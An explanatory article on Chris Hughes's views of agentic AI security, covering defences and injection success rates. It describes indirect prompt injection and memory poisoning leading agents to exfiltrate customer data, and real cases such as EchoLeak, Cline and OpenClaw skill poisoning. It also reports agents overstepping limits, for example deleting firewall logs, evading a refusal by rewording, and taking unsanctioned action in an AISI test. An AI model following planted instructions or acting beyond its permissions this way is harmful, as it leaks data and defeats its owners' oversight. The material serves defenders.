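# Chris Hughes on the security threats of agentic AI systems

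## Who Chris Hughes is and why he says agents change the security problem

Agentic AI security is the part of computer security that deals with AI agents. These are language models connected to tools, data, credentials and often memory, which choose and carry out steps towards a goal. Companies use them to reset passwords, provision accounts, process disputes and act on email. Chris Hughes, a security practitioner who writes the newsletter Resilient Cyber, argues that agents have shifted the main risk of AI in business from what a model might write to what an agent can do with the access its owner has given it.

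Hughes worked in ordinary software security before he turned to AI agents. He has about 20 years of experience in the field, in the US Department of Defense, elsewhere in the federal government and in private firms. He co-founded one of those firms, the digital services company Aquia, and became its president and chief executive in August 2024, as Intelligence Community News reported in *Aquia names co-founder Chris Hughes president and CEO*. He also held a Cyber Innovation Fellowship at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), where he worked on software supply chains and application security, according to Zenity's *Chris Hughes* page.

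His books have also moved from conventional software to AI agents. In a December 2025 issue of Resilient Cyber, he recalled writing *Software Transparency* (2023) with Tony Turner after attackers had reached thousands of organisations through SolarWinds, a supplier of network software, and through a flaw in the logging library Log4j. *Effective Vulnerability Management* (2024), written with Nikki Robinson, covers how to decide which known flaws to fix. Ken Huang then approached him to write *Securing AI Agents*, which Springer published in 2025. Hughes also sat on the expert board that reviewed the first Top 10 for Agentic Applications, a list of the main risks of agents from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free security guidance. In a January 2026 issue of Resilient Cyber, he described himself as one of the list's contributors.

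Hughes has financial and professional interests in agent security. Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, made him its VP of Security Strategy at the start of 2026, a move he announced in the 8 January issue of his newsletter, Resilient Cyber. He had praised the firm's research and interviewed its founder in late 2025, according to an earlier issue. He concludes that companies must watch and control their agents while the agents run, and Zenity sells that kind of product. Investors value the product highly; Zenity (2026) announced a $125 million funding round in August. The newsletter also takes paid sponsors, some of them in the same trade. A June 2026 issue carried an advertisement, marked as sponsored, for a guide to agent authorisation. Hughes also reviews frameworks that he or his co-author, Huang, helped to make. Huang created MAESTRO, a method for working out what can go wrong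 in an agent system. It is unclear whether Hughes still holds the Zenity post, because in November 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance's *Chris Hughes* profile gave his title only as founder of Resilient Cyber.

### The parts of an agent

An AI office assistant might read a company's incoming email, look up customer records and send replies. When a customer writes to ask why her refund is late, software around the model puts her message into the model's input, along with the company's standing instructions and a list of the tools the model may call. A tool is a function that lets an agent act outside the model, for example by querying a database or sending an email.

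The model cannot open the database itself, so it writes a request, in a fixed format, to run the lookup tool on the customer's name. The surrounding software runs the query and adds the result to the model's input. The model reads the record and either calls another tool or drafts a reply and calls the tool that sends it. This loop repeats until the task is done or the software stops it.

The database and the mail server both require a login or a key, so the assistant holds credentials, either its own or ones borrowed from an employee. The database treats any query with a valid key as valid, whatever led the model to make it. Memory consists of notes that the software keeps between tasks (for example, that a customer has complained twice) and later feeds back into the model's input.

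In 2026 guidance written with partner agencies, the Australian Cyber Security Centre divides an agent in nearly the same way, into a language model, external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. The agencies point out that each part widens the attack surface, meaning the points where an attacker can influence or enter a system. For a simple website chatbot, most of that surface is the box where visitors type. For the office assistant, it includes any email a stranger sends, the free-text fields in customer records, the stored notes, the tools' code and the keys.

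The traditional answer to a large attack surface is least privilege, which means giving a user or program only the access its task needs. The assistant needs to read the record of the person who wrote in and answer that person, but it does not need to export the customer table or write to the finance director. The agencies say organisations often grant far more access than this at the design stage, and one of their examples is an email assistant with write access to any inbox.

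### Why he puts the risk in action

Hughes made his case most fully in "Securing AI Where It Acts", an article Zenity published before his keynote of the same name at a Cloud Security Alliance summit. He begins with early work on AI security, which dealt with models, their training data, their false statements and the safety of prompts. He thinks that focus was reasonable while AI produced only text, images and recommendations. He then distinguishes agents from four things that security teams tend to confuse them with.

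A chatbot answers a prompt and stops, whereas an agent keeps working after the first request, often across several systems, and adapts to what it finds there. An agent may also handle the same request differently each time, unlike robotic process automation, the scripted software that many offices use to copy data between programs, which always repeats the same steps. Agents choose their actions as they run, while ordinary applications execute logic that a programmer fixed beforehand. Hughes treats the model as one ingredient, to which a company must add identity, tools, memory and data access before it has a system that can operate inside its business.

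Hughes concludes from these comparisons that security risk appears when an agent acts and "does not emerge when a model generates text." It appears when an agent reads sensitive data, calls privileged tools, chains actions across systems, makes consequential decisions that no person reviews, or runs continuously in production. Each of these enlarges the blast radius, which is how much damage one failure can do. He argues that reviews before deployment and alerts after an incident come at the wrong time, and that defenders need to see what an agent is doing, and why, while it does it.

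A month or so later, Hughes wrote in Resilient Cyber that a model on its own can do fairly limited damage because a person usually stands between its output and the world. If the model invents a refund policy, a clerk can catch the error before it does any harm. If the same model can send email itself, the message goes out without that check. Companies can restore the check by requiring a person to approve each action, but Hughes doubts that people can keep up with the speed of agents.

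The part of Hughes's thesis about text is too strong, and he does not hold to it himself. In the later article he acknowledges that data leakage, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its safety rules) and prompt injection (text that overrides the instructions a model was given) are still valid risks. A chatbot with customer records in its input can disclose them in an answer without calling any tool.

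The half of the slogan about action also needs some repair. A payroll script that runs unsupervised every night under an administrator's password, reading everyone's salary and moving money between systems, meets nearly every condition on Hughes's list, and companies have used such scripts for decades. So what is new must include more than acting with great privilege and no supervision. The office assistant differs from the script because nobody wrote down its steps in advance, and because text from strangers helps determine them. Both points are in Hughes's account (his comparison with scripted automation depends on the first), but the slogan rather obscures them. They also support his conclusion better than the slogan does, since an auditor can read the payroll script before it runs but can't read actions the assistant has yet to choose.

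In the article, Hughes lists the risks that practitioners are seeing, but he gives no incidents or counts to show how often they occur, so his argument rests on how agents work.

### The frameworks and the missing word

In February 2026 Hughes extended the argument to governance. He wrote that the three most often cited documents are the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute; the EU AI Act; and ISO 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. "None of them contain a single mention of agentic AI," he wrote. He said he had searched all three for "agent" and "agentic" and found nothing. He called this a structural failure and attributed it to the age of the texts, slow revision procedures, and drafters who are often removed from technical practice.

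A word search can show that a word is absent from the frameworks, but not that they "don't account for autonomous actions and agency", as Hughes claims. Suppose a law requires companies to keep records of what their AI systems do and to put a competent person in charge of them. Both duties would apply to the owner of the office assistant, because it is an AI system, even if the law's drafters had never heard of agents. To show a gap in the law, Hughes would have to name something harmful that an agent does and that no general duty covers, and he does not attempt this provision by provision.

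His complaint is more convincing if it is about a lack of specific instructions. A manager with a general duty to oversee the assistant still has to decide for herself whether to approve each email before it goes out, how long the assistant's memory should last, and whose credentials it should carry. Hughes thinks organisations must for now write their own rules on topics including permission boundaries, tool use and interactions between agents, which a broad framework could easily omit.

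The claim about NIST is in tension with what Hughes wrote weeks earlier in "Securing AI Where It Acts". There he said that NIST, through this same framework and related guidance, continues to emphasise autonomy and real-world impact, and he offered this as a sign that standards bodies were converging on agents. He later used the framework as one of his three examples of neglect. The two statements are compatible if the emphasis on autonomy is mostly in the related guidance, or if the framework covers autonomy prominently without using the word "agent". In the second case, the missing word is weak evidence of neglect.

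Hughes acknowledged that work had started. In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public for information on how to develop and deploy agents securely, a process he expected to take many months.

### What the security agencies advised

Guidance specifically about agents came sooner, from another source. On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026) announced *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*, which it wrote with the US National Security Agency and the national cyber security centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

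The agencies agree with much of Hughes's diagnosis. In one of their scenarios, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts for convenience, and checks those permissions only once, at launch. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, gains all the agent's permissions, and uses them to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because each action carries a trusted identity. The agencies call this a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks it. In another scenario, an insider asks a software-updating agent to install a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to. The agencies invented both scenarios to explain the mechanism, so they don't show how often it occurs.

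The agencies differ from Hughes on the remedy. They argue that AI systems are IT systems, so organisations should secure them within their existing cyber security frameworks, using least privilege, layered defences, monitoring and incident response, rather than set up a separate discipline. Hughes describes "a fundamental shift in the risk surface" for which the old frameworks are unfit. But the two positions are closer than they sound. The agencies concede that the relevant standards are immature and that governance designed for people does not always work for agents. Hughes wrote in January that the new kinds of attack on AI had mostly not materialised on the scale of ransomware, and that he expected the real incidents to come from "age old problems" attached to new technology, such as companies not knowing which agents they have.

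The agencies are much more cautious than Hughes about whether to deploy agents at all. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, never to give them broad or unrestricted access, and to ask first whether a simpler change would do, including dropping the task. By that standard, a company should not deploy the office assistant as described, because customer records are sensitive. Hughes writes for companies that have already decided to adopt agents, or whose staff have adopted them without asking, and he wants controls that reduce risk "without slowing adoption".

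The guidance is voluntary, and Hughes has doubts about official advice in general. When the cyber agencies of the same five countries issued a separate statement in June 2026 on how fast AI was speeding up attacks, he replied that they were recommending basic practices that organisations should already have had in place. "We can't 'Call to Action' our way out of a market failure," he wrote, and he saw little prospect of change without regulation or different market incentives.

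### His position since July 2026

By May 2026 Hughes was complaining of repetition as well as silence. He observed that two years of threat lists, risk frameworks and governance principles for agents mostly describe the same problem from slightly different angles. His later writing sharpens his thesis. The subtitle of his 24 August article, "It Was Never the Model", directs practitioners to the harness, the software around a model that supplies its tools and checks its actions. He was responding to OWASP's 2026 list of risks for applications built on language models. *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026* (Meiri, 2026) notes that "Excessive Agency" had risen to third place on that list. A September issue of Resilient Cyber included the headline "Agents as Insider Threats".

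Some of his own reporting counts against the word "never". In June he cited Mozilla's automated search for flaws in the Firefox browser as proof that the system matters more than the model, and credited the custom harness with the breakthrough. But he also reported in the same item that the search found twelve times as many vulnerabilities after Mozilla switched to a stronger model. That case is about finding flaws, not containing agents, but a model that is better at finding ways into software is presumably also harder for a given harness to contain.

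An incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which Hughes discussed on 6 August for its lessons to businesses, bears more directly on his thesis. AISI's *Incident Report* discloses that AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine test of hacking ability. The harm came from what the agents did, as Hughes would predict. But the testers had given the agents access to the open internet and disabled some of the safety filters, so the incident doesn't show how much protection those filters would have provided.

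## How hidden instructions become harmful actions through tools and memory

The main way an attacker might make an agent cause harm is indirect prompt injection. The attacker hides instructions in content the agent will read, such as a web page or an email, and the agent follows them using the password it already has, so the attacker doesn't need one.

### Why a model mixes up instructions and data

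Web programmers have faced a similar problem for almost thirty years. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form field, such as one for a surname, and a carelessly written site includes it in its own query. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the surname to the database separately, so the database can never run the surname as a command.

Language models have no such separate channel. Everything in the office assistant's input reaches the model as one run of text, from which it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that developers may therefore never eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection. In his example, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate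 hides a line in hers telling the model to approve her for interview. The model may follow the instruction.

David C would rather treat the model as a confused deputy, tricked into misusing its authority. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". He advises designers to assume that someone will fool the model and to limit the consequences. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he adds, it may be a bad place to use a language model. Hughes relayed this argument in a January 2026 issue of Resilient Cyber.

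Developers train a model to rank its owner's instructions above anything in an email, and models mostly comply. But this is a learned tendency, and an attacker can keep trying new wording until something overcomes it.

### One hostile email

The office assistant receives an email that looks like a refund enquiry but contains text, invisible to a human reader, asking for other customers' details. A filter could stop the email at this point. Most such filters are classifiers, models trained to recognise injection attempts, and they miss some because an attacker can rephrase the same request endlessly. Accepting mail only from known senders would be more reliable, but a customer service address has to accept mail from strangers.

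The software then adds the email to the model's input. It can label the text as outside material, which makes the model less likely to obey instructions in it. It can also take tools away from the model at this point. David C recommends limiting a model's privileges to those of the person whose text it is processing, a rule that came out of an exchange between Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, an assistant handling a customer's email could see only what that customer may see.

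Next, the model starts working on the attacker's request as well as the refund. Training may prevent this. If it doesn't, a separate check could compare the planned action with the original task and halt the agent when they don't match. OWASP recommends checking intent this way before high-impact actions, as Hughes noted in his Resilient Cyber summary of its list of agent risks.

The assistant now calls the lookup tool, which it is allowed to use, and requests fifty customers' records. The surrounding software could block this request with a fixed rule, because the task concerns only one customer. Without such a rule, the assistant sends the records outside the company in a reply.

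For a similar attack on an email agent, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, suggests in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* that the agent be allowed to write only to approved recipients. That would help less here because the attacker wrote in as a customer, so a reply to him looks proper and protection depends on the limit on records. The Forum also describes what practitioners call the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An agent that lacks any one of these can't leak data in this way, but the office assistant needs all three to do its job.

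Microsoft patched a flaw of this kind, known as EchoLeak, in its Copilot assistant. In the version given in Prem AI's *Prompt Injection Attacks in 2025*, a user asked Copilot to summarise a presentation that had instructions hidden in its speaker notes, and Copilot returned the user's recent emails.

### Misused permissions and needless ones

Least privilege would remove the assistant's ability to read fifty customer records in a single task, because its job doesn't require it. But the assistant does have to read one customer's record and reply to her, and it can misuse those permissions by sending the record to the wrong person. To prevent this, the owner has to restrict how the assistant uses the permissions, which is harder than removing ones it doesn't need.

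In a February 2026 issue of Resilient Cyber, Hughes described an example of needless access at the coding tool company Cline. Cline used an agent to sort incoming bug reports and let it run commands and write files. Adnan Khan, a security researcher, found that anyone with a GitHub account could put instructions in a report's title and, after several more steps, reach the keys Cline used to publish its software. He wrote to the company for five weeks without a reply. When he went public on 9 February, Cline removed the agent within half an hour. It later confirmed that someone had published an unauthorised version of its package, which for eight hours also installed a different agent on users' machines. The investigation was still open when Hughes wrote.

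The study *Agents of Chaos* is the best illustration in Hughes's newsletter of how permissions an agent does need can be misused. Researchers at Northeastern, Harvard, Carnegie Mellon and other institutions ran five agents for two weeks with email accounts, file storage and persistent memory. Hughes reported in another February issue of Resilient Cyber that one agent refused to "share" personal data but complied when someone asked it to "forward" the same emails. An email agent must be able to forward mail, so removing the tool would not have been a solution. The study shows that such failures happen, but five agents are too few to show how often.

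### When the planted text stays in memory

In memory poisoning, an attacker plants false or hostile content in an agent's memory to influence its later decisions. Suppose the hostile email causes the assistant to save a note that refund correspondence should also go to an outside "audit" address. Nothing leaks until a week later, when a real customer asks about her refund. The software then adds the note to the model's input, and the assistant copies her details to the attacker. A filter on incoming mail doesn't catch the attack at this point because the customer's email is harmless, and the original message may already be gone.

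The best time to stop this attack is when the agent writes the note. The software can refuse to store anything derived from a stranger's email, or it can keep each customer's notes separate so that one sender's text never enters another's case. OWASP recommends much the same, along with encrypting what the agent stores. Encryption does little against this attack because the agent writes the bad note itself, using its authorized access. If the note is stored anyway, limiting who the agent can email helps more than it did against the single email, because the "audit" address belongs to nobody in the conversation.

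Hughes calls agent memory "the new attack surface" and argues that legitimate and malicious changes to it are "technically identical operations". That is true of the write operation itself, but software can also record where each note came from, which distinguishes a note typed by an administrator from one that came from an email. Notes are harder to judge by origin when the agent composes them from several sources, only some of which are trustworthy.

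His evidence comes from the bug bounty team 0din, which studied 918 sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and counted 138 manipulation attempts and 127 safety refusals. The team found that agents trust the record of their own conversation even though someone can alter it. In fabricated sessions with the earlier refusal removed, models invented an authorisation for hacking tests. This supports the general worry about stored text, but it concerns conversation history more than long-term notes, and the attacker has to be able to edit that history, which a stranger sending an email ordinarily can't do. The counts also don't measure how often a planted note succeeds in a later session.

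### How often injection works

Much more data is available on single-session attacks. In February 2026 Hughes praised Anthropic for publishing data on prompt injection that he thought "every vendor should be forced to publish". The data come from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the technical report Anthropic issued with the model. The figures below are for the model without extended thinking, a mode in which it reasons at length before acting. The safeguards are mainly classifiers that scan for injections and warn the model.

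| Type of agent | Attempts allowed | Attacks succeed without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0% | 0% |
| Computer use (clicking and typing on a screen) | 1 | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Computer use | 200 | 85.7% | 64.3% |
| Web browser | 10 | 2.83% | 0.77% |
| General tool use | 100 | 14.8% | not reported |

When an attacker had several attempts, Anthropic counted the attack as successful if any attempt worked. Extended thinking lowered the highest attack success rates for computer use to 78.6% and 57.1%, but raised the rate in the tool-use test to 21.7%. Anthropic could not explain the increase.

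The coding and computer-use tests used different attacks, but VentureBeat, whose article Hughes's discussion closely follows, presented them as the same attack in two settings and concluded from the gap in results that narrow agents are safer than broad ones. That conclusion may still be true. Anthropic had asked the security firm Gray Swan for a stronger computer-use attacker because the old one had a 0% success rate against an earlier Claude model with extended thinking. Against Opus 4.6 without extended thinking, the old attacker succeeded 7.14% of the time after 200 attempts, compared with 85.7% for the new one. Anthropic adds that real rates are probably lower because the new test uses a simplified scenario in which the agent can always find the injection. The test also seems to have had only about 14 attack goals, since every 200-attempt figure for computer use is a multiple of one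 fourteenth.

The tool-use figure comes closest to an independent large-scale test. Gray Swan built that benchmark with the UK's AI Security Institute. It took attacks from an arena where thousands of expert testers compete to break leading models, chose those that had worked on several models, and ran them in 19 scenarios that Anthropic could not see. The Decoder had reported a 63% success rate after 100 attempts against the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, but the Opus 4.6 card gives 16.5% for the same model, after Anthropic and Gray Swan corrected grading errors. The two figures may also cover different sets of attacks, since Anthropic has stopped reporting attacks by malicious users.

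Later cards show lower rates, with one exception. AgentShield's *Anthropic Published a 31.5% Hijack Rate* says Anthropic reported that, without safeguards, an adaptive attacker hijacked Claude Opus 4.8's browser agent 31.5% of the time across 129 web environments kept out of training. Two months later, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported a rate of zero for Claude Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios. If that zero includes safeguards, part of the drop comes from filters around the model. Even with no successes in 129 trials, the true rate could be as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. On a general Gray Swan test with 15 attempts, the rate fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5.

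OpenAI's August 2026 figures for its GPT-5.6 models show that indirect attacks are much harder to resist than direct ones. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the instructions, succeeded against the Sol model about 0.05% of the time, while instructions hidden in content the agent reads succeeded 3.77% of the time. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, GPT-6 Astra in September (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026) and Claude Fable 5.2 in November.

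A low attack success rate offers less protection if attackers can keep trying. When attacks on its browser agent succeeded about 1% of the time, Anthropic wrote that this was still a meaningful risk. If each of 100 hostile emails had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, since attackers seem unable to achieve some goals however often they try, but achieve others quickly. The true figure could therefore be well below 63%, though it would still be much higher than 1%.

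### The 73% figure

In the same issue where he praised Anthropic's data, Hughes wrote that prompt injection appears "in over 73% of production deployments", next to a mention of OWASP's 2025 list. The figure has no sound source. The VentureBeat article Hughes was following doesn't contain it. Prem AI credits it to OWASP and unnamed security audits, while SoftwareSeni credits Cisco. ENERGENAI, in a post online by March 2026, credits OWASP's 2026 list, which OWASP did not publish until August.

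The figure's meaning would be unclear even if someone had measured it. If "appears" means that a deployment is open to injection, then David C's argument implies that the share should be close to 100% of systems that read outside text. If it means that somebody has attacked the deployment, the public record suggests a low share. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reported that OWASP again ranked prompt injection first in its August 2026 list for language model applications, but acknowledged that it would not make the top ten on recorded incidents alone. OWASP thinks the count is low because defenders work hard to prevent such attacks. That is possible, but the count would also be low if attackers found it easier to use stolen passwords.

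OWASP's June 2026 report on agent security lists actual vulnerabilities, vendor advisories and breaches, whereas the previous year's edition listed plausible threats, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026). But a list of cases can't show what share of deployments is affected.

### Fixed rules, trained models and judges

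Hughes wants the decisive controls outside the model. In January he endorsed an argument by the security firm Lakera against using a second language model to judge the first. The judge has to read the same hostile text, so the same trick may work on it. Lakera concluded, "If your defense can be prompt injected, it's not a defense." Hughes prefers deterministic controls, which are rules that ordinary software applies the same way whatever the model has read. He praised a design by Phil Windley in which a policy engine checks every tool call before it runs. He also praised OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which restricts browsing to cached pages and switches off Agent Mode.

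CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google and ETH published in 2025, keeps more of the agent's usefulness. It converts the trusted command into a small program and tracks where every piece of data came from. For the office assistant, the program might look up the sender's record, draft an answer and send it. Text from the email can supply values, such as an order number, but it can't add a step that fetches other people's records. The email can still contain false information, such as a wrong order number, which may produce a wrong answer.

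Fixed rules depend on the judgment of the person who writes them. Shortly before the Opus 4.6 release, researchers at the security firm PromptArmor used a planted document to get Anthropic's Cowork agent to send out a user's confidential files. The agent's sandbox rules blocked traffic to most destinations but allowed it to Anthropic's servers, and the attack used that route. Rules also make agents less useful. The Frontier Model Forum doubts that rules alone can balance security and utility, and recommends adding classifiers.

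The gains from training are considerable. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes how Anthropic exposed Claude to injections in simulated web pages during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. In the browser test from the Opus 4.6 card, with no safeguards and no extended thinking, attackers succeeded in 49% of scenarios against Claude Sonnet 4.5, 16% against Opus 4.5 and 3% against Opus 4.6. Because all three models faced the same test, these results are better evidence of progress than figures from different cards, though other changes between the models may have contributed to the improvement.

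Model-based defences also help, including the kind of judge that Lakera rejects. Meta combines a classifier with an auditor that checks whether an agent is still pursuing its task. According to VentureBeat, the combination cut successful attacks from 17.6% to 1.75% on a public benchmark of 97 tasks. The attacks in a public benchmark don't adapt to the defence, though, and Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks give false comfort. But Anthropic's own classifiers faced an adaptive attacker in the browser test, and they cut successful attacks on Opus 4.5 from 16% of scenarios to under 2%.

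So Lakera's maxim sets the wrong standard. An owner's expected loss depends on how many attacks arrive, how often they work and how much damage each success does. Training and classifiers reduce how often attacks work, while a rule that confines the assistant to one customer's record reduces the damage, even when the model follows the attacker's instructions. Hughes has good reason to want the rule first, because an owner can check it in advance and rewording the email doesn't change it. He also asks for "defense-in-depth", which leaves room for training and classifiers.

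### When a person should approve

Hughes doubts that people can keep pace with agents, but he has recommended guidance that asks for human approval. In January he singled out human approval of sensitive actions as a critical recommendation in a guide to the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. He also praised advice from Germany's cyber security agency, the BSI, to require a user's explicit confirmation before execution.

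His best evidence that people stop checking comes from Anthropic's study of millions of interactions with Claude Code. By his account, users with at least 750 sessions let the agent run without approving each step more than 40% of the time. Runs at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. Hughes found this alarming and wrote of "agents running autonomously for 45 minutes at a time", but only about one run in a thousand lasts that long. These users are also mostly programmers, who can often undo a bad change to their code but couldn't take back an email full of customer records.

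Anthropic also found that on complex tasks Claude stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it, which Hughes considers encouraging. These pauses help with honest misunderstandings but offer little protection against injection, because the attacker is trying to confuse the same model that decides when to pause.

The two positions are compatible if people approve only risky actions and fixed rules decide which actions are risky. Say the office assistant sends 300 replies a day. A clerk who has to approve all of them will soon click through without reading. If the software shows her only replies that contain more than one customer's data or go to an address not on file, she may see five, which she has time to read. She should see the actual recipient and contents rather than the model's explanation, since OWASP warns that agents can produce convincing rationales for harmful actions.

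This works only if every route out of the system goes through the checkpoint. Ari Marzuk, who found more than 30 vulnerabilities in AI coding tools, told Hughes that data still leaked in his tests when approval controls were on. It also works less well when many agents act in parallel and influence one another. The Frontier Model Forum considers it impractical to review each output in that setting.

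## Excessive permissions, machine identities and third-party add-ons

The harm a fooled agent can do depends on what its credentials allow. The office assistant has to read the customer database and send mail. Its owner can grant these permissions in several ways, most of which give it more access than it needs.

### How an agent gets its authority

The company can create a service account, which is a login for software rather than a person. An administrator then picks a role for it. Ready-made roles tend to be broad, so the assistant may be able to read the whole customer table even though each enquiry concerns one row.

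Running the assistant inside a clerk's own logged-in session is quicker. The assistant can then open whatever she can, including her payslips and the shared finance folder, and everything it does is logged under her name. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, describes handing one's login to an agent as already common. They object that nobody can later prove whether the person or the agent made a given transaction.

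An API key is a string of characters that a program sends with each request. The service checks only the key, so anyone who copies it can use it. Fisher and Galluzzo add that people leave these keys in configuration files and logs, and that the keys usually give access to everything the service offers. A key that lets the assistant send mail may therefore also let it delete mailboxes.

A delegated token is generally the best of these. The clerk approves a request on screen, and the mail service issues a token that lists what the assistant may do and can expire. Most such tokens follow a standard called OAuth. Their permissions are often broad, though. For example, permission to send mail doesn't limit who can receive it. A newer extension, Rich Authorization Requests, lets a program request narrower permission, such as to send one reply to one address.

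Authority can also pass between agents. Suppose the assistant hands approved refunds to a second agent that makes payments. If the assistant forwards its own token, the payments agent gains access to mail and customer records it doesn't need. If the payments agent uses its own account, anyone who tricks the assistant can reach the payment system, even though the assistant isn't authorized to make payments. A safer design narrows the authority at each step, so that the payments agent can pay only a specific customer, for a specific case, up to a set amount. In the 10 February issue of Resilient Cyber (2026), Hughes relayed Apurv Garg's argument that agents can chain actions across platforms until they hold privileges no single employee would have.

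### An old failure with more accounts

Hughes calls identity and access management "the bane of cybersecurity's existence for years". In his review of OWASP's agent risks in Resilient Cyber, he argues that companies have never managed their employees' accounts properly, and that agents will make this worse because each one brings its own accounts and keys. Fisher and Galluzzo similarly describe most of the identity problems of agents as ones that have troubled the field for decades.

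A non-human identity (NHI) is an account or credential that software uses. OWASP published a list of the ten main NHI risks for 2025, and Hughes reviewed each entry in Resilient Cyber. His review doesn't mention AI agents, which lends some support to his claim that the problem predates them.

Four of the entries matter most for agents, and a single key can have all four faults. Suppose a developer sets up a trial of the office assistant and gives it an administrator's key, because working out the exact permissions would take days (excess privilege). The key has no expiry date (a long-lived secret). A second team copies it for a sales agent (reuse). The company drops the assistant in the autumn, but nobody cancels the key, because the sales agent would stop working (poor offboarding). Two years later, an attacker finds the key in an old configuration file and can still use it to get administrator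 access.

Fixing any one of these flaws would have limited the damage. A short-lived key would have expired, one with narrow permissions would have given access to little, and the company could have cancelled an unshared one without breaking anything else. Hughes likewise expects the combination of long-lived, over-permissive and forgotten identities to work out "not well."

In the Cline incident, the keys that an attacker could reach through the bug-sorting agent were for the company's nightly test build, but they had the same publishing permissions as the keys for the finished product, Hughes reported in the 17 February issue of Resilient Cyber. OWASP recommends separate identities for test and production systems. Hughes warns that such advice is simple to state but very hard to follow in a firm with thousands of accounts and several systems for managing them.

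### His figures

The same review gives three ratios of non-human to human identities. Hughes begins with 10,000 non-human "connections/credentials" for every 1,000 users, or 10 for each user. He then says there may be 10 to 50 times as many non-human identities as human ones, and ends with 30 to 50 times as many, which triples his lowest estimate. He introduces the first figure with "It is estimated" and names no source for any of them.

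The ratios also differ in what they count. A firm with 1,000 employees and 2,000 service accounts, each with five keys, has a ratio of 10 to 1 if it counts credentials and 2 to 1 if it counts identities. A high ratio isn't necessarily bad. If the firm replaces one shared administrator key with a separate identity with narrow permissions for each of 50 agents, it has 49 more identities and is safer.

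Hughes misstates an IBM figure. In his February article on governance, which he republished in Resilient Cyber, he wrote that "97% of organizations reported an AI-related security incident" and lacked proper access controls for AI. IBM (2025) announced that 13% of organisations reported breaches of AI models or applications, and that 97% of that group said they lacked the controls. IBM's *2025 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2025) covered 600 organisations, and American Banker's *How AI is changing the cost of a data breach* applied the 13% to all 600. That makes about 78 organisations with an AI breach, of which about 76 lacked controls, whereas Hughes's wording would mean that 582 had an incident and lacked controls.

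The correct figure gives him some support, since 97% of the organisations that had an AI breach lacked proper access controls. It would be more useful alongside the same figure for organisations that had no AI breach. If most of those also lacked controls, we could infer little about the cause from the 97%. IBM also counted breaches of all AI models and applications, not just agents.

### OpenClaw

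In early 2026 Hughes followed a case in which many of these faults appeared on people's own computers. Peter Steinberger had released a free, open-source agent called Clawdbot, which users instruct through ordinary chat apps. By 3 February it had become Moltbot and then OpenClaw. It has a lasting memory and can control a browser, run commands and read files. Stanislav Fort, whose company searches for flaws in OpenClaw, wrote in *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures* that people were connecting it to their email and calendars, and that developers were giving it keys to their infrastructure.

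On 27 January, Hughes wrote in Resilient Cyber that the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly had found hundreds of the program's gateways open to the public. The gateway routes messages, runs tools and holds the credentials. O'Reilly found them with Shodan, a search engine for machines reachable from the internet. He then tested the registry where users share skills, which are folders with a file of written instructions for the agent and sometimes scripts it can run. He uploaded a skill with a harmless hidden payload. Developers in seven countries downloaded it, and it executed commands on their machines.

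Criminals were doing the same thing around that time. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that the firm Koi Security disclosed on 1 February a poisoning campaign in the registry, by then called ClawHub. Within days, analysts traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. The skills stole passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallets. An attacker needed only an instruction file and an account more than a week old to publish a skill.

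O'Reilly also found that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had left open a database containing every agent's secret key. Anyone could have taken control of any agent on the site, Hughes wrote in the 3 February issue of Resilient Cyber (2026). A week later he reported that the research firm Gartner was telling companies to block OpenClaw and replace any credentials it had touched. On 17 February he reported that an OpenClaw release had fixed more than 40 vulnerabilities, and that over 30,000 copies had been exposed on the internet. That count and O'Reilly's hundreds may come from different methods, so comparing them doesn't measure growth. The exposed copies were also not necessarily compromised.

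Hughes also welcomed the security programme that the project's maintainers, who were unpaid volunteers, set up in February with O'Reilly's help. In September the security firm Trail of Bits completed an audit that confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, two of them high-severity and none critical, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026). OpenClaw fixed all those it could act on. Some of the recurring flaws were in delegation, where permissions didn't carry over properly when a request passed through several steps.

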